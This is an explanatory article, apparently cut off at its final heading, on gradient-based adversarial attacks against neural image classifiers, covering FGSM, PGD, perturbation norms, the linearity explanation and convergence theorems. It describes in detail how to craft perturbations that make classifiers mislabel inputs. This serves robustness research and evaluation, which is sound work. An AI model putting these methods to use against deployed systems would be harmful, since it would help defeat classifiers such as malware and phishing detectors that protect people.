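# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on neural classifiers: how they work and what has been proved about them

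## Classifiers, loss functions and permitted perturbations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) give a typical case. They add a pattern invisible to the human eye to a photograph of a pig, and an image classifier then labels the photograph as an airliner.

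Gradient-based attacks are the standard way to find such patterns when the attacker has a copy of the network. The attacker uses calculus to compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the network's error, and then changes the pixels in the direction that raises the error. Two groups of researchers showed independently in 2013 that this works on neural networks. Others have since tried to explain why it works so well, and to build networks that withstand it. Most of that research concerns image classifiers.

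### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, with one number per pixel for greyscale images and three for colour. Three image datasets recur throughout the research. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels each, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

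A classifier with K classes is a function that takes the d numbers of an input x and returns K raw scores z_1, …, z_K, called logits. The classifier's label for x is the class with the highest logit. A neural network computes the logits in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because ReLU is linear on each side of zero, a network built from it is piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible inputs divides into regions within which every logit is a linear function of x.

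The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

If y is the correct class and p_y is the probability the classifier gives it, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is close to zero when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0. The margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the other logits, measures more directly whether the classifier is right. It is positive when the predicted label is correct and negative when it is wrong.

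Suppose a classifier has three classes (cat, dog and truck) and the image shows a cat. The table gives made-up logits for the original image and two altered versions.

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 0.35 | 1.0 | cat |
| Version A | 1.4, 1.6, −1.0 | 0.433, 0.528, 0.039 | 0.84 | −0.2 | dog |
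| Version B | 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 1.00 | 0.1 | cat |

Version A of the cat image fools the classifier and version B doesn't, yet B has the higher cross-entropy because some of its probability has moved from "cat" to two other classes, neither of which has overtaken "cat". A cross-entropy below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct label, because the correct class then has more than half of the probability. With K classes, a cross-entropy above log K guarantees a wrong label. Between these values, the label can be right or wrong at the same loss. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this range is 0.69 to 6.9.

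### Two gradients of the same loss

The loss depends on both the pixels x and the network's weights θ. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. In an attack, as Mądry and colleagues describe it, the attacker holds θ fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss.

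Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the loss back towards the input. For example, suppose a small network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and its output is the sum over k of w_k · max(0, v_k·x + b_k). Its derivative with respect to pixel i is the sum of w_k v_ki over the hidden units for which v_k·x + b_k is positive. For a CIFAR-10 image, the input gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value, while the weight gradient may have millions. The input gradient generally differs from one image to another, except that the gradient of a linear classifier's score is the same list of weights for every image.

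### How large a change

An attacker who may change an image without limit can simply replace the pig with an airliner, so the problem needs a cap on the change. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of d numbers that the attacker adds to x. The usual caps use one of three norms:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
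- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the perturbation may have. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to 8.

The same budget permits very different perturbations in different norms. An ℓ2 budget of 1 lets an attacker change a single colour value from fully off to fully on, or change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 4.6 steps each on the 0–255 scale. An ℓ1 budget of 1 allows the same change to a single value, but less than a tenth of a step per value when spread evenly over the whole image. A robustness figure therefore means little without both the norm and ε.

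These norms are meant to keep a change small enough that the true class stays the same, so that any change of label is the classifier's mistake. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such distance perfectly measures what people see as similar. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call norm-bounded attacks a highly limited model of real threats, but defend the model because it is precise enough to test and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Real attackers often use cruder methods. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified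 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images without optimising anything.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and which changes are allowed. With that in place, the attack on an image x with correct class y is a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d,

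where L is a loss such as cross-entropy and the last condition keeps every pixel value valid. FGSM, which takes one gradient step, and PGD, which takes many, are both approximate methods for this problem.

The attacker wants to change the label but tries to raise the loss L instead, because the label stays constant as the pixels change, until it jumps, and so has no useful gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call L a surrogate. An attack can raise the surrogate and still fail. One that reached version B in the table, for example, would have raised the loss a good deal without changing the label. The negative of the margin can also serve as the loss, and it becomes positive exactly when the label is wrong.

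An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular class t, so the attacker typically minimises the loss for t instead of maximising the loss for y. The difference matters most when there are many classes. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack on an image of a dog succeeds if the classifier outputs the wrong breed, whereas making it output "fire engine" may take a larger change to the image. Carlini and Wagner therefore report targeted results separately for the easiest target class, the hardest, and one chosen at random.

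NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has little or none and can at most send it queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. A gradient-based attacker needs white-box access or a substitute network whose gradients are similar enough. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should assume the attacker has full knowledge, following the rule in cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the method secret. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse doesn't hold.

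### The discovery papers of 2013

Work on evading classifiers began with spam filters. By 2004 researchers had shown that spammers could evade linear filters. In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recall that around 2010 many people in the field thought nonlinear classifiers might be harder to fool.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published in 2013 and posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested that idea with gradients. Their classifiers used a single score to separate malicious inputs from legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input and takes small steps down the gradient of the score. Whenever a step goes further than a set distance from the start, the attacker projects the point back onto the edge of the permitted region. They preferred to push the score as low as possible rather than stop just past the threshold,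 because a defender can easily shift a threshold.

They illustrated the method on MNIST by altering an image of a "3" until a linear classifier classified it as a "7". The ℓ1 budget was 5,000/255, enough to switch about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Their main test was on malware in PDF files. The classifiers counted keywords, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes). An attacker who didn't know the classifier and trained a substitute on 100 samples did only slightly worse.

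Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, who came from image recognition, named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They fixed a target class and looked for the perturbation of smallest ℓ2 norm that would produce it, rather than fixing a budget and raising the loss. Finding the smallest perturbation exactly is hard, so they minimised c‖δ‖ plus the loss for the target class, using a standard gradient-based optimiser called L-BFGS, and searched for a value of c that gave a small successful perturbation. The fixed-budget and smallest-perturbation formulations are linked, because an adversarial example exists within ε exactly when the smallest successful perturbation is no larger than ε.

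For every network and image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. On AlexNet, the leading ImageNet classifier of the day, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

They compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel reduced the accuracy of one network with two hidden layers to zero, while random noise at 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on only 4.3% of the images. So the network tolerated most changes but failed along particular directions that random sampling would rarely hit. Depth was not the cause, since a linear classifier on the same digits also failed under adversarial changes of 0.062. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial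 Examples*, later complained that people kept treating the problem as a flaw of deep networks even though linear classifiers share it.

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Neural networks seemed much more robust than support vector machines in the PDF experiments because their gradients were often too small for the attack to follow. Biggio and colleagues explained that the output s of their network passed through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, which puts a factor s(1 − s) into the gradient. When s is 0.999, the factor is about 0.001, so for most malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps without making progress. When the researchers added a second term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones, the attack could move again and evaded the networks much more often, which showed that the networks had been vulnerable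 before the change too.

The basic difficulty in measuring robustness is that an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack changes the label on 400 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 50%. The attack has found adversarial examples for 400 images, but it may have missed some within the budget for the other 500. A better attack might lower the figure to 35% or to zero, and no further attack can raise it. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a proof that covers every permitted perturbation.

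Ordinary accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it is an average and sampling can estimate it. But sampling reveals little about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, so that a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An exact search for the worst perturbation is usually infeasible for a network of realistic size, so researchers use the strongest attack they have instead.

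Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 published papers. For all but two of the classifiers, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) offers a partial check on the attacks. Researchers modify the defended classifier so that it certainly has adversarial examples within the budget, then run the same attack on it. If the attack also fails on the modified classifier, its failure on the original is not evidence of robustness.

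## One gradient step and the linear approximation

The simplest gradient-based attack computes the gradient once and takes a single step. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is close to its first-order expansion,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ,

where g·δ is the sum of g_i δ_i over all d coordinates. The attacker can't influence L(x), so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

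### The best step for each norm

An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change each coordinate by up to ε. To increase the linearised loss as much as possible, the attacker moves each coordinate by the full ε, upwards where g_i is positive and downwards where it is negative. This step is ε·sign(g), which raises the linearised loss by ε(|g_1| + … + |g_d|), or ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this method as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

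Under an ℓ2 budget, g·δ is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when δ points along g, so the best step is the gradient rescaled to length ε. Under an ℓ1 budget, the absolute changes to the coordinates can sum to at most ε, and each unit of change to coordinate i, made in the direction of g_i's sign, increases g·δ by |g_i|. The best step therefore changes only the coordinate with the largest |g_i|, by the full ε.

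The table works this out for a made-up gradient g = (6, −3, 2) and ε = 0.1.

| Budget | Best step | Rise in linearised loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × (6 + 3 + 2) = 1.1 |
| ℓ2 | (0.086, −0.043, 0.029) | 0.1 × √(36 + 9 + 4) = 0.7 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 |

In each case the gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the largest value of g·δ over all δ of norm at most 1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states this as a lemma. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) gives the best step for general p, in which coordinate i moves in proportion to |g_i| raised to the power q − 1, with the sign of g_i. At p = 2 the power is 1, so the step is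 proportional to the gradient. As p goes to infinity, the power falls to 0 and only the signs remain.

The sign step is best only for ℓ∞. It changes a pixel with a negligible gradient as much as one with a large gradient, which doesn't increase the perturbation's size under ℓ∞ but wastes some of the allowed perturbation under the other two norms. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) compared attacks on ImageNet classifiers in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, holding the total perturbation equal. The repeated sign attack needed more iterations than any of the other attacks, despite its reputation for speed.

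Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. For ℓ∞, the attacker can clip any value that leaves the range, and the step is still the best one for the linearised loss. For ℓ1, the range changes the best step. A common ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, but no single value can change by more than 1, so the step can't put the whole budget on one coordinate. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that the best step takes the coordinates in decreasing order of |g_i| and pushes each to 0 or 1 until the budget runs out. A random pixel value can move by half a unit on average, so the step changes roughly 2ε coordinates, or about 24 of the 3,072. Steps that sparse make slow progress, so the paper's attack starts with steps that change a fifth of all coordinates.

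### The distance to the boundary

The same reasoning estimates how large a budget the attacker needs. Let m(x) be the margin at x. To first order, a perturbation of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖∇m‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. The margin therefore reaches zero at about

ε = m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖\*.

An input is easy to attack if its margin is small or if the margin falls steeply.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the formula is exact if one ignores the pixel range, because the margin is a linear function and the expansion has no error. No perturbation shorter than m/‖∇m‖\* can remove the margin, and the best step of that length removes it. With more classes, the attacker computes the distance for each wrong class and takes the smallest, which may not be the distance to the runner-up class. Suppose "dog" trails "cat" by 1 and that gap has a gradient of dual norm 50, while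 "truck" trails by 3 with a gradient of dual norm 300. The distances are then 0.02 for "dog" and 0.01 for "truck".

Balda and colleagues derive the formula for gaps between class probabilities. Logits are safer, because softmax flattens out when the classifier is confident. For a linear two-class classifier with a logit margin of 4, the formula gives the true distance to the boundary when applied to logits, but almost seven times that distance when applied to probabilities. For a ReLU network, even the logit version is exact only if the boundary lies within the same linear region as x. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on how sharply the boundary bends.

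### Why many small changes add up

A linear score on a CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 weights. If they all have magnitude w, with various signs, a sign step with ε = 8/255 moves every coordinate in the harmful direction and changes the score by 3,072 × (8/255) × w, or about 96w.

Suppose the attacker instead picks each sign by coin toss. Each coordinate still moves by 8/255, but the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation √3,072 × (8/255) × w, or about 1.7w. The sign step produces a change √d times as large as this standard deviation, or about 55 times here. Fewer than one in ten million random sign patterns would produce a change of even 10w. This is why the random noise that Szegedy and colleagues added to their digits did so little harm.

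Training on random noise does not protect networks against FGSM, for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel. Under FGSM with the same limit, these networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the test images, compared with 89.4% without noise training.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the change in the score grows in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this, pointing out that weights usually shrink as d grows. Standard initialisation gives the weights a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the score in the same range whatever the input size. The sign step then changes the score by ε√d. With ε = 8/255, that is about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph.

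### The linearity explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas many researchers in 2014 suspected extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose units such as ReLU and maxout (which outputs the largest of several linear functions) because nearly linear functions are easy to train. They also tune sigmoid networks to stay where the sigmoid is almost straight. If a network is close to linear around an image, thousands of tiny changes should add up to fool it, as they do with a linear classifier, and one gradient step should be enough to find them.

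One step was often enough to cause misclassification. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a linear softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network to 89.4%, with the maxout network averaging 97.6% confidence in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87% of the images with ε at about a fifth of the pixels' standard deviation. Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked the logits for one digit image as they varied ε along the FGSM direction. The logits changed along straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. The straightness alone proves little, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction. The persistence is more informative, because it means that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than tiny scattered pockets.

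The hypothesis explains why shallow linear classifiers are vulnerable, why a single gradient step works and why noise doesn't. But linearity and high dimension are not enough on their own to make a classifier vulnerable, because the natural difference between classes also adds up over pixels. Suppose the average images of two classes differ by 0.5 in every pixel, in the direction of the weights. The average score of each class is then 768w from the threshold, and a sign step changes the score by only 96w, too little to move an average image across it. A linear classifier is vulnerable only if its margins are small compared with the ℓ1 norm of its weights, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why training should produce such classifiers.

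A second difficulty is that attacks with many steps beat attacks with one. If the loss were linear across the whole permitted region, FGSM would find the maximum in a single step. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites this as evidence that local nonlinearity matters. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that for imperceptible perturbations the first-order term dominated in practice, and that average gradient norms tracked vulnerability closely. The two findings are compatible because the gradient at x can account for most of the increase in loss, while later steps add the rest by using recomputed gradients.

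Researchers still use the linear picture. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) predicts from a theory of linear classifiers that the standard measure of error under attack rises as models become more overparameterised, and reports the same trend for a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 256 units on synthetic data. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear a network is. This is a poor measure because a perfectly linear classifier with wide margins would show no drop, and a network trained on single-step attacks can withstand FGSM yet fail against multi-step attacks.

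The field has not settled on the linear explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) write that there is no consensus on the basic mechanism. They favour superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere. In their toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, they tested only how robustness training affects superposition.

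### A theorem about FGSM and ReLU networks

Dou, Osher and Wang (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, claim to prove that FGSM can fool any convolutional network with ReLU units "within a specific regime". Their theorems establish the weaker result that the step does not lower the loss.

For a linear classifier with softmax, this holds for every ε, because cross-entropy is then a convex function of the input, and a convex function never falls below its tangent. The argument gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem, since the loss must rise by at least ε‖g‖₁.

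For a network with one hidden layer, they require that no hidden unit receives an input of exactly zero and that

ε < (smallest absolute input to any hidden unit) / (largest sum of absolute weights into any hidden unit).

Under this condition no ReLU switches on or off during the step, so the network acts as a linear classifier throughout and the first theorem applies. For deeper networks, the paper simply assumes that no ReLU input changes sign. Convolutions are linear, so the result also covers convolutional networks. The paper's explicit bound on ε for deep networks is too large, because it divides by the weights of each layer alone. Earlier layers may have enlarged the perturbation, so a safe bound would divide by the product of the norms of all layers up to that point.

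The condition is very restrictive. For a rough estimate, suppose 1,000 hidden units each take 3,072 pixels of typical size 0.5 as input, with random weights of size 1/√3,072. The units' weighted sums have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the one closest to zero is typically around 0.0006. The absolute weights into each unit add up to about 55, so the theorem covers budgets only up to about 0.00001, nearly 3,000 times smaller than 8/255. The bound is conservative because it allows for the worst possible perturbation for each unit. But even a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel with random signs would switch about 20 of the 1,000 units.

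A higher loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label either, as version B of the cat image showed. At budgets small enough for the theorem, most images will keep their label. The gradient of any differentiable function points uphill for small enough steps, and the theorem adds an explicit range in which this holds. The evidence that FGSM fools real networks comes from experiments.

The targeted version needs a further limit on ε even for a linear classifier, because a step down a convex function can overshoot the minimum. Dou and colleagues used ten steps to make a classifier label CIFAR-10 cats as dogs, and the success rate rose with step size up to 0.015 and then fell.

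### Whether ℓ1 attacks need concentrated changes

Under the linear approximation, the optimal ℓ1 perturbation is very different from the optimal ℓ∞ one, because it changes only a few coordinates, each as far as possible. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether attacks depend on this concentration. They kept the ℓ1 budget fixed (4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 20 on ImageNet) and capped the change to any single coordinate. They ran three established ℓ1 attacks on six ordinary classifiers under progressively tighter caps, and recorded the tightest cap at which each attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success.

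That cap was 32/255 or lower in all 18 combinations, and 2/255 in two of them. The median attack kept 97% of its success, though this partly reflects the 95% rule for choosing the cap. Capping also spread the perturbations out. At equal ℓ1 size, capping one attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 reduced its typical largest change from 0.31 to 0.06 and raised the effective number of changed coordinates, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², from 37 to 90.

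The attack succeeds more often when it applies the cap during the search. When the researchers ran it without a cap and trimmed the large changes afterward, it succeeded on 47% of the images, compared with 92% when it could move the trimmed amount to other pixels.

These results are consistent with the first-order theory. With budget B and cap c, the best linear step spreads the budget over the B/c coordinates with the largest gradients, and its gain is B times the average size of those gradients. A budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255 require 64 coordinates, about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image. If the top 2% of gradient entries are similar in size, the cap reduces the gain only slightly. Without the cap, the best linear step changes a single coordinate, but many other steps gain nearly as much.

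Networks trained to resist attacks behaved less uniformly. For two networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, one of the ℓ1 attacks fell below 95% of its uncapped success under every cap tested. Such training hardens a network against small changes to every pixel, so the attacks that still work plausibly rely on large changes to a few pixels.

The percentages also depend on how good the uncapped attack was. On an ImageNet vision transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, even though every perturbation allowed under the cap was also allowed without it. With a cap of 4/255, it succeeded on 67.25%, which is 106% of the uncapped result but 85% of the best result found.

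## Projected gradient descent and what is proved about its convergence

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step of FGSM with many smaller ones and recomputes the gradient after each. Biggio and colleagues used an early version in 2013, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) made PGD the usual test of a network's robustness. The method is called "descent" because optimisation textbooks minimise functions, and an attacker who raises the loss is minimising its negative.

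### The algorithm

For an image x with correct class y, the attack runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting point x_0, either x itself or x plus a random perturbation from the permitted set.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current point x_t. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. Take a step of size α in the best direction for the norm. This adds α·sign(g) for ℓ∞ and α·g/‖g‖₂ for ℓ2.
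4. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted point if it has left the permitted set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from a new random point if the attack has failed. The attack succeeds on an image if any of its runs does.

The ℓ∞ projection treats each coordinate separately. It cuts δ_i back to ε if it is larger and up to −ε if it is smaller, then clips x_i + δ_i to the range from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 projection leaves δ alone if its length is at most ε, and otherwise shrinks the whole vector to length ε:

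δ → δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂).

Clipping to the pixel range afterwards never lengthens δ, so the result stays within the budget, but it may no longer be the nearest permitted point.

Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because every pixel value then moves by exactly α, which makes α easier to set. The steps must also add up to enough distance to cross the permitted interval. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, their attack during training took seven steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel value by at most 14 levels on the 0–255 scale. The interval is 16 levels wide, so from a random start, a value that needs to reach one particular end will fall short one time in eight. Twenty steps remove that limit, and they lowered the trained network's measured robust accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, though the extra steps may have helped in other ways too.

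### Three steps in two dimensions

For an image with two pixels, let a and b be the changes to the pixels, measured in levels. The budget is 8 levels in the ℓ∞ norm, the step size is 4, and the made-up loss is 10a + ab − 5b. Its gradient is (10 + b, a − 5), so raising b lowers the loss when a is below 5 and raises it when a is above 5. Suppose the random start is (3, 2), where the loss is 26.

| Step | Gradient | After the sign step | After projection | Loss |
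|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, −2) | (7, −2) | (7, −2) | 66 |
| 2 | (8, 2) | (11, 2) | (8, 2) | 86 |
| 3 | (12, 3) | (12, 6) | (8, 6) | 98 |

A fourth step reaches the corner (8, 8), where the loss is 104, the highest value in the permitted square. FGSM would use the gradient (10, −5) at the original image and jump to (8, −8), where the loss is only 56. PGD's first step also moved b in the wrong direction, but the second gradient corrected this.

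Under an ℓ2 budget of 8, the projection in the second row would instead shrink the point (11, 2), which has length 11.2, to about (7.9, 1.4). If the first pixel could rise by only 5 levels before reaching maximum brightness, clipping would then give (5, 1.4), but the nearest permitted point to (11, 2) is (5, 2).

### Linear classifiers

The attacker wants to maximise the cross-entropy, which is convex in the input when the classifier is linear. Convexity makes the cross-entropy easy to minimise, because every local minimum is global. But a convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, many of which can be local maxima.

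This causes no trouble with two classes, because the best single step for the norm already solves the problem, but with three classes PGD can fail. Suppose one pixel can change by δ between −1 and 1, and the logits are 0 for "cat", −1 + 0.9δ for "dog" and −3 − 5δ for "truck". At the original image, the loss increases with δ, which raises the "dog" logit, because "truck" still has a very low probability. PGD with small steps therefore moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 0.64 and the label is still "cat". At δ = −1 the loss is 2.14 and the label is "truck". A uniformly random start would lead to "truck" about 48% of the time, so a few restarts would almost certainly find it. The attacker can also avoid relying on random starts by attacking each wrong class separately, since the gap between two logits is linear in δ.

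PGD provably converges when the attacker minimises a convex loss. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, consider a defender who chooses at random among several two-class linear classifiers. For labels y = ±1, they give each classifier the loss max(y(w·x + b), 0), which is positive when the classifier is right and zero when it is wrong. Running PGD on a weighted sum of these losses within an ℓ2 ball of radius ε brings the sum within τ of its global minimum in O(ε²/τ²) iterations.

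If some permitted perturbation fools every classifier, the sum's global minimum is zero and PGD approaches it. If no such perturbation exists, minimising the sum may not fool as many classifiers as possible, because the sum also depends on how far each remaining classifier is from an error. Perdomo and Singer prove that finding the best perturbation is NP-hard when the number of classifiers can grow, even if every classifier is linear, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

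### Smooth losses and stationary points

A neural network's loss is usually neither convex nor concave in the input, so much less is certain. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. If the attacker takes plain gradient steps of size 1/β and projects onto a convex set, then each step raises the loss by at least

(β/2) · ‖δ_{t+1} − δ_t‖₂².

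Let R be the difference between the loss's maximum and its starting value. The loss can't rise by more than R in total, so at least one of the first T steps must have a squared length of at most 2R/(βT). As T grows, the attack comes arbitrarily close to a point where the step would not move it.

Such a point is called stationary. Either the gradient is zero there, or it points straight out of the permitted region and the projection cancels the step. For a general smooth loss, standard theory guarantees only a stationary point, which may be the global maximum, a poor local maximum, such as δ = 1 in the example above, or a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

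Attacks in practice often don't meet even these conditions. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite β exists. A fixed sign step also doesn't shrink near a maximum, so a pixel whose best value lies inside the permitted interval keeps jumping back and forth across that value. The projection holds the pixel in place if its best value is at the end of the interval.

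By the inequality above, projection cannot spoil a small plain gradient step. Sign steps with ℓ∞ clipping are also fairly safe, because clipping can shorten or cancel a pixel's move but never reverse it. With other update directions, clipping might remove the helpful part of a step and leave the harmful part.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how often this matters in an unusual case, attacking classifiers that keep adjusting themselves to incoming unlabelled images. Their update direction combined one gradient for success with another for stealth. Between 3.2% and 3.4% of the projected updates failed to lower the attacker's loss, which this attack minimises. That count includes failures with other causes, such as too long a step, so projection caused at most 3.4% of updates to fail. Rejecting all the failed updates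 changed the attack's success rate by less than 0.4 percentage points.

### A theorem for wide random networks

Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that PGD does better than reach an arbitrary stationary point on one kind of network. The network has a single hidden layer of m units and one output,

f(x) = a_1·s(w_1·x) + … + a_m·s(w_m·x), where s(t) = log(1 + e^t).

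The function s is softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The weights are random, as they are before training. Each entry of w_r comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and each a_r is 1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. The loss is the squared error (y − f)². The attacker starts at a random point in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε and takes plain gradient steps of size η. The theorem also assumes that the error |y − f| stays between two positive bounds throughout the ball, because the gradient of the squared error is zero wherever f equals y.

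The result holds with high probability under three conditions:

- The width m is at least of order d^(5/2).
- The budget ε is below a threshold of order 1/(log m)².
- The step size η is below both ε² and a threshold of order 1/(log m)².

Within a number of iterations of order η^(−2), PGD then reaches a point on the surface of the ball whose distance from a local maximum is at most of order η^(1/2). Halving that distance bound requires cutting η to a quarter, which multiplies the iteration bound by 16. In a further result, the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/s after s steps near the maximum, and the squared distance to the maximum falls at the same rate.

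The proof first shows that the gradient doesn't vanish inside the ball and that every step that stays inside raises the loss by at least an amount of order η, so the attack can't stall there. On the surface, projection cancels the outward part of each step and leaves the part along the surface, up to an error of at most 4/ε times the squared length of the step. Deng and colleagues show that the loss has no saddle points on the surface, and that the attack moves along the surface to a local maximum without getting stuck nearby.

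The theorem guarantees only a local maximum, which may be far below the global one. It doesn't cover sign steps, ℓ∞ budgets, pixel ranges, ReLU, cross-entropy or deeper networks. Most importantly, it applies to a network before training, while attackers care about trained ones. It also requires a very wide network. For MNIST images, d^(5/2) is about 17 million hidden units, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies this number. A random network this wide is nearly linear across a very small ball, so the theorem covers a comparatively easy case.

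### Many starts, similar losses

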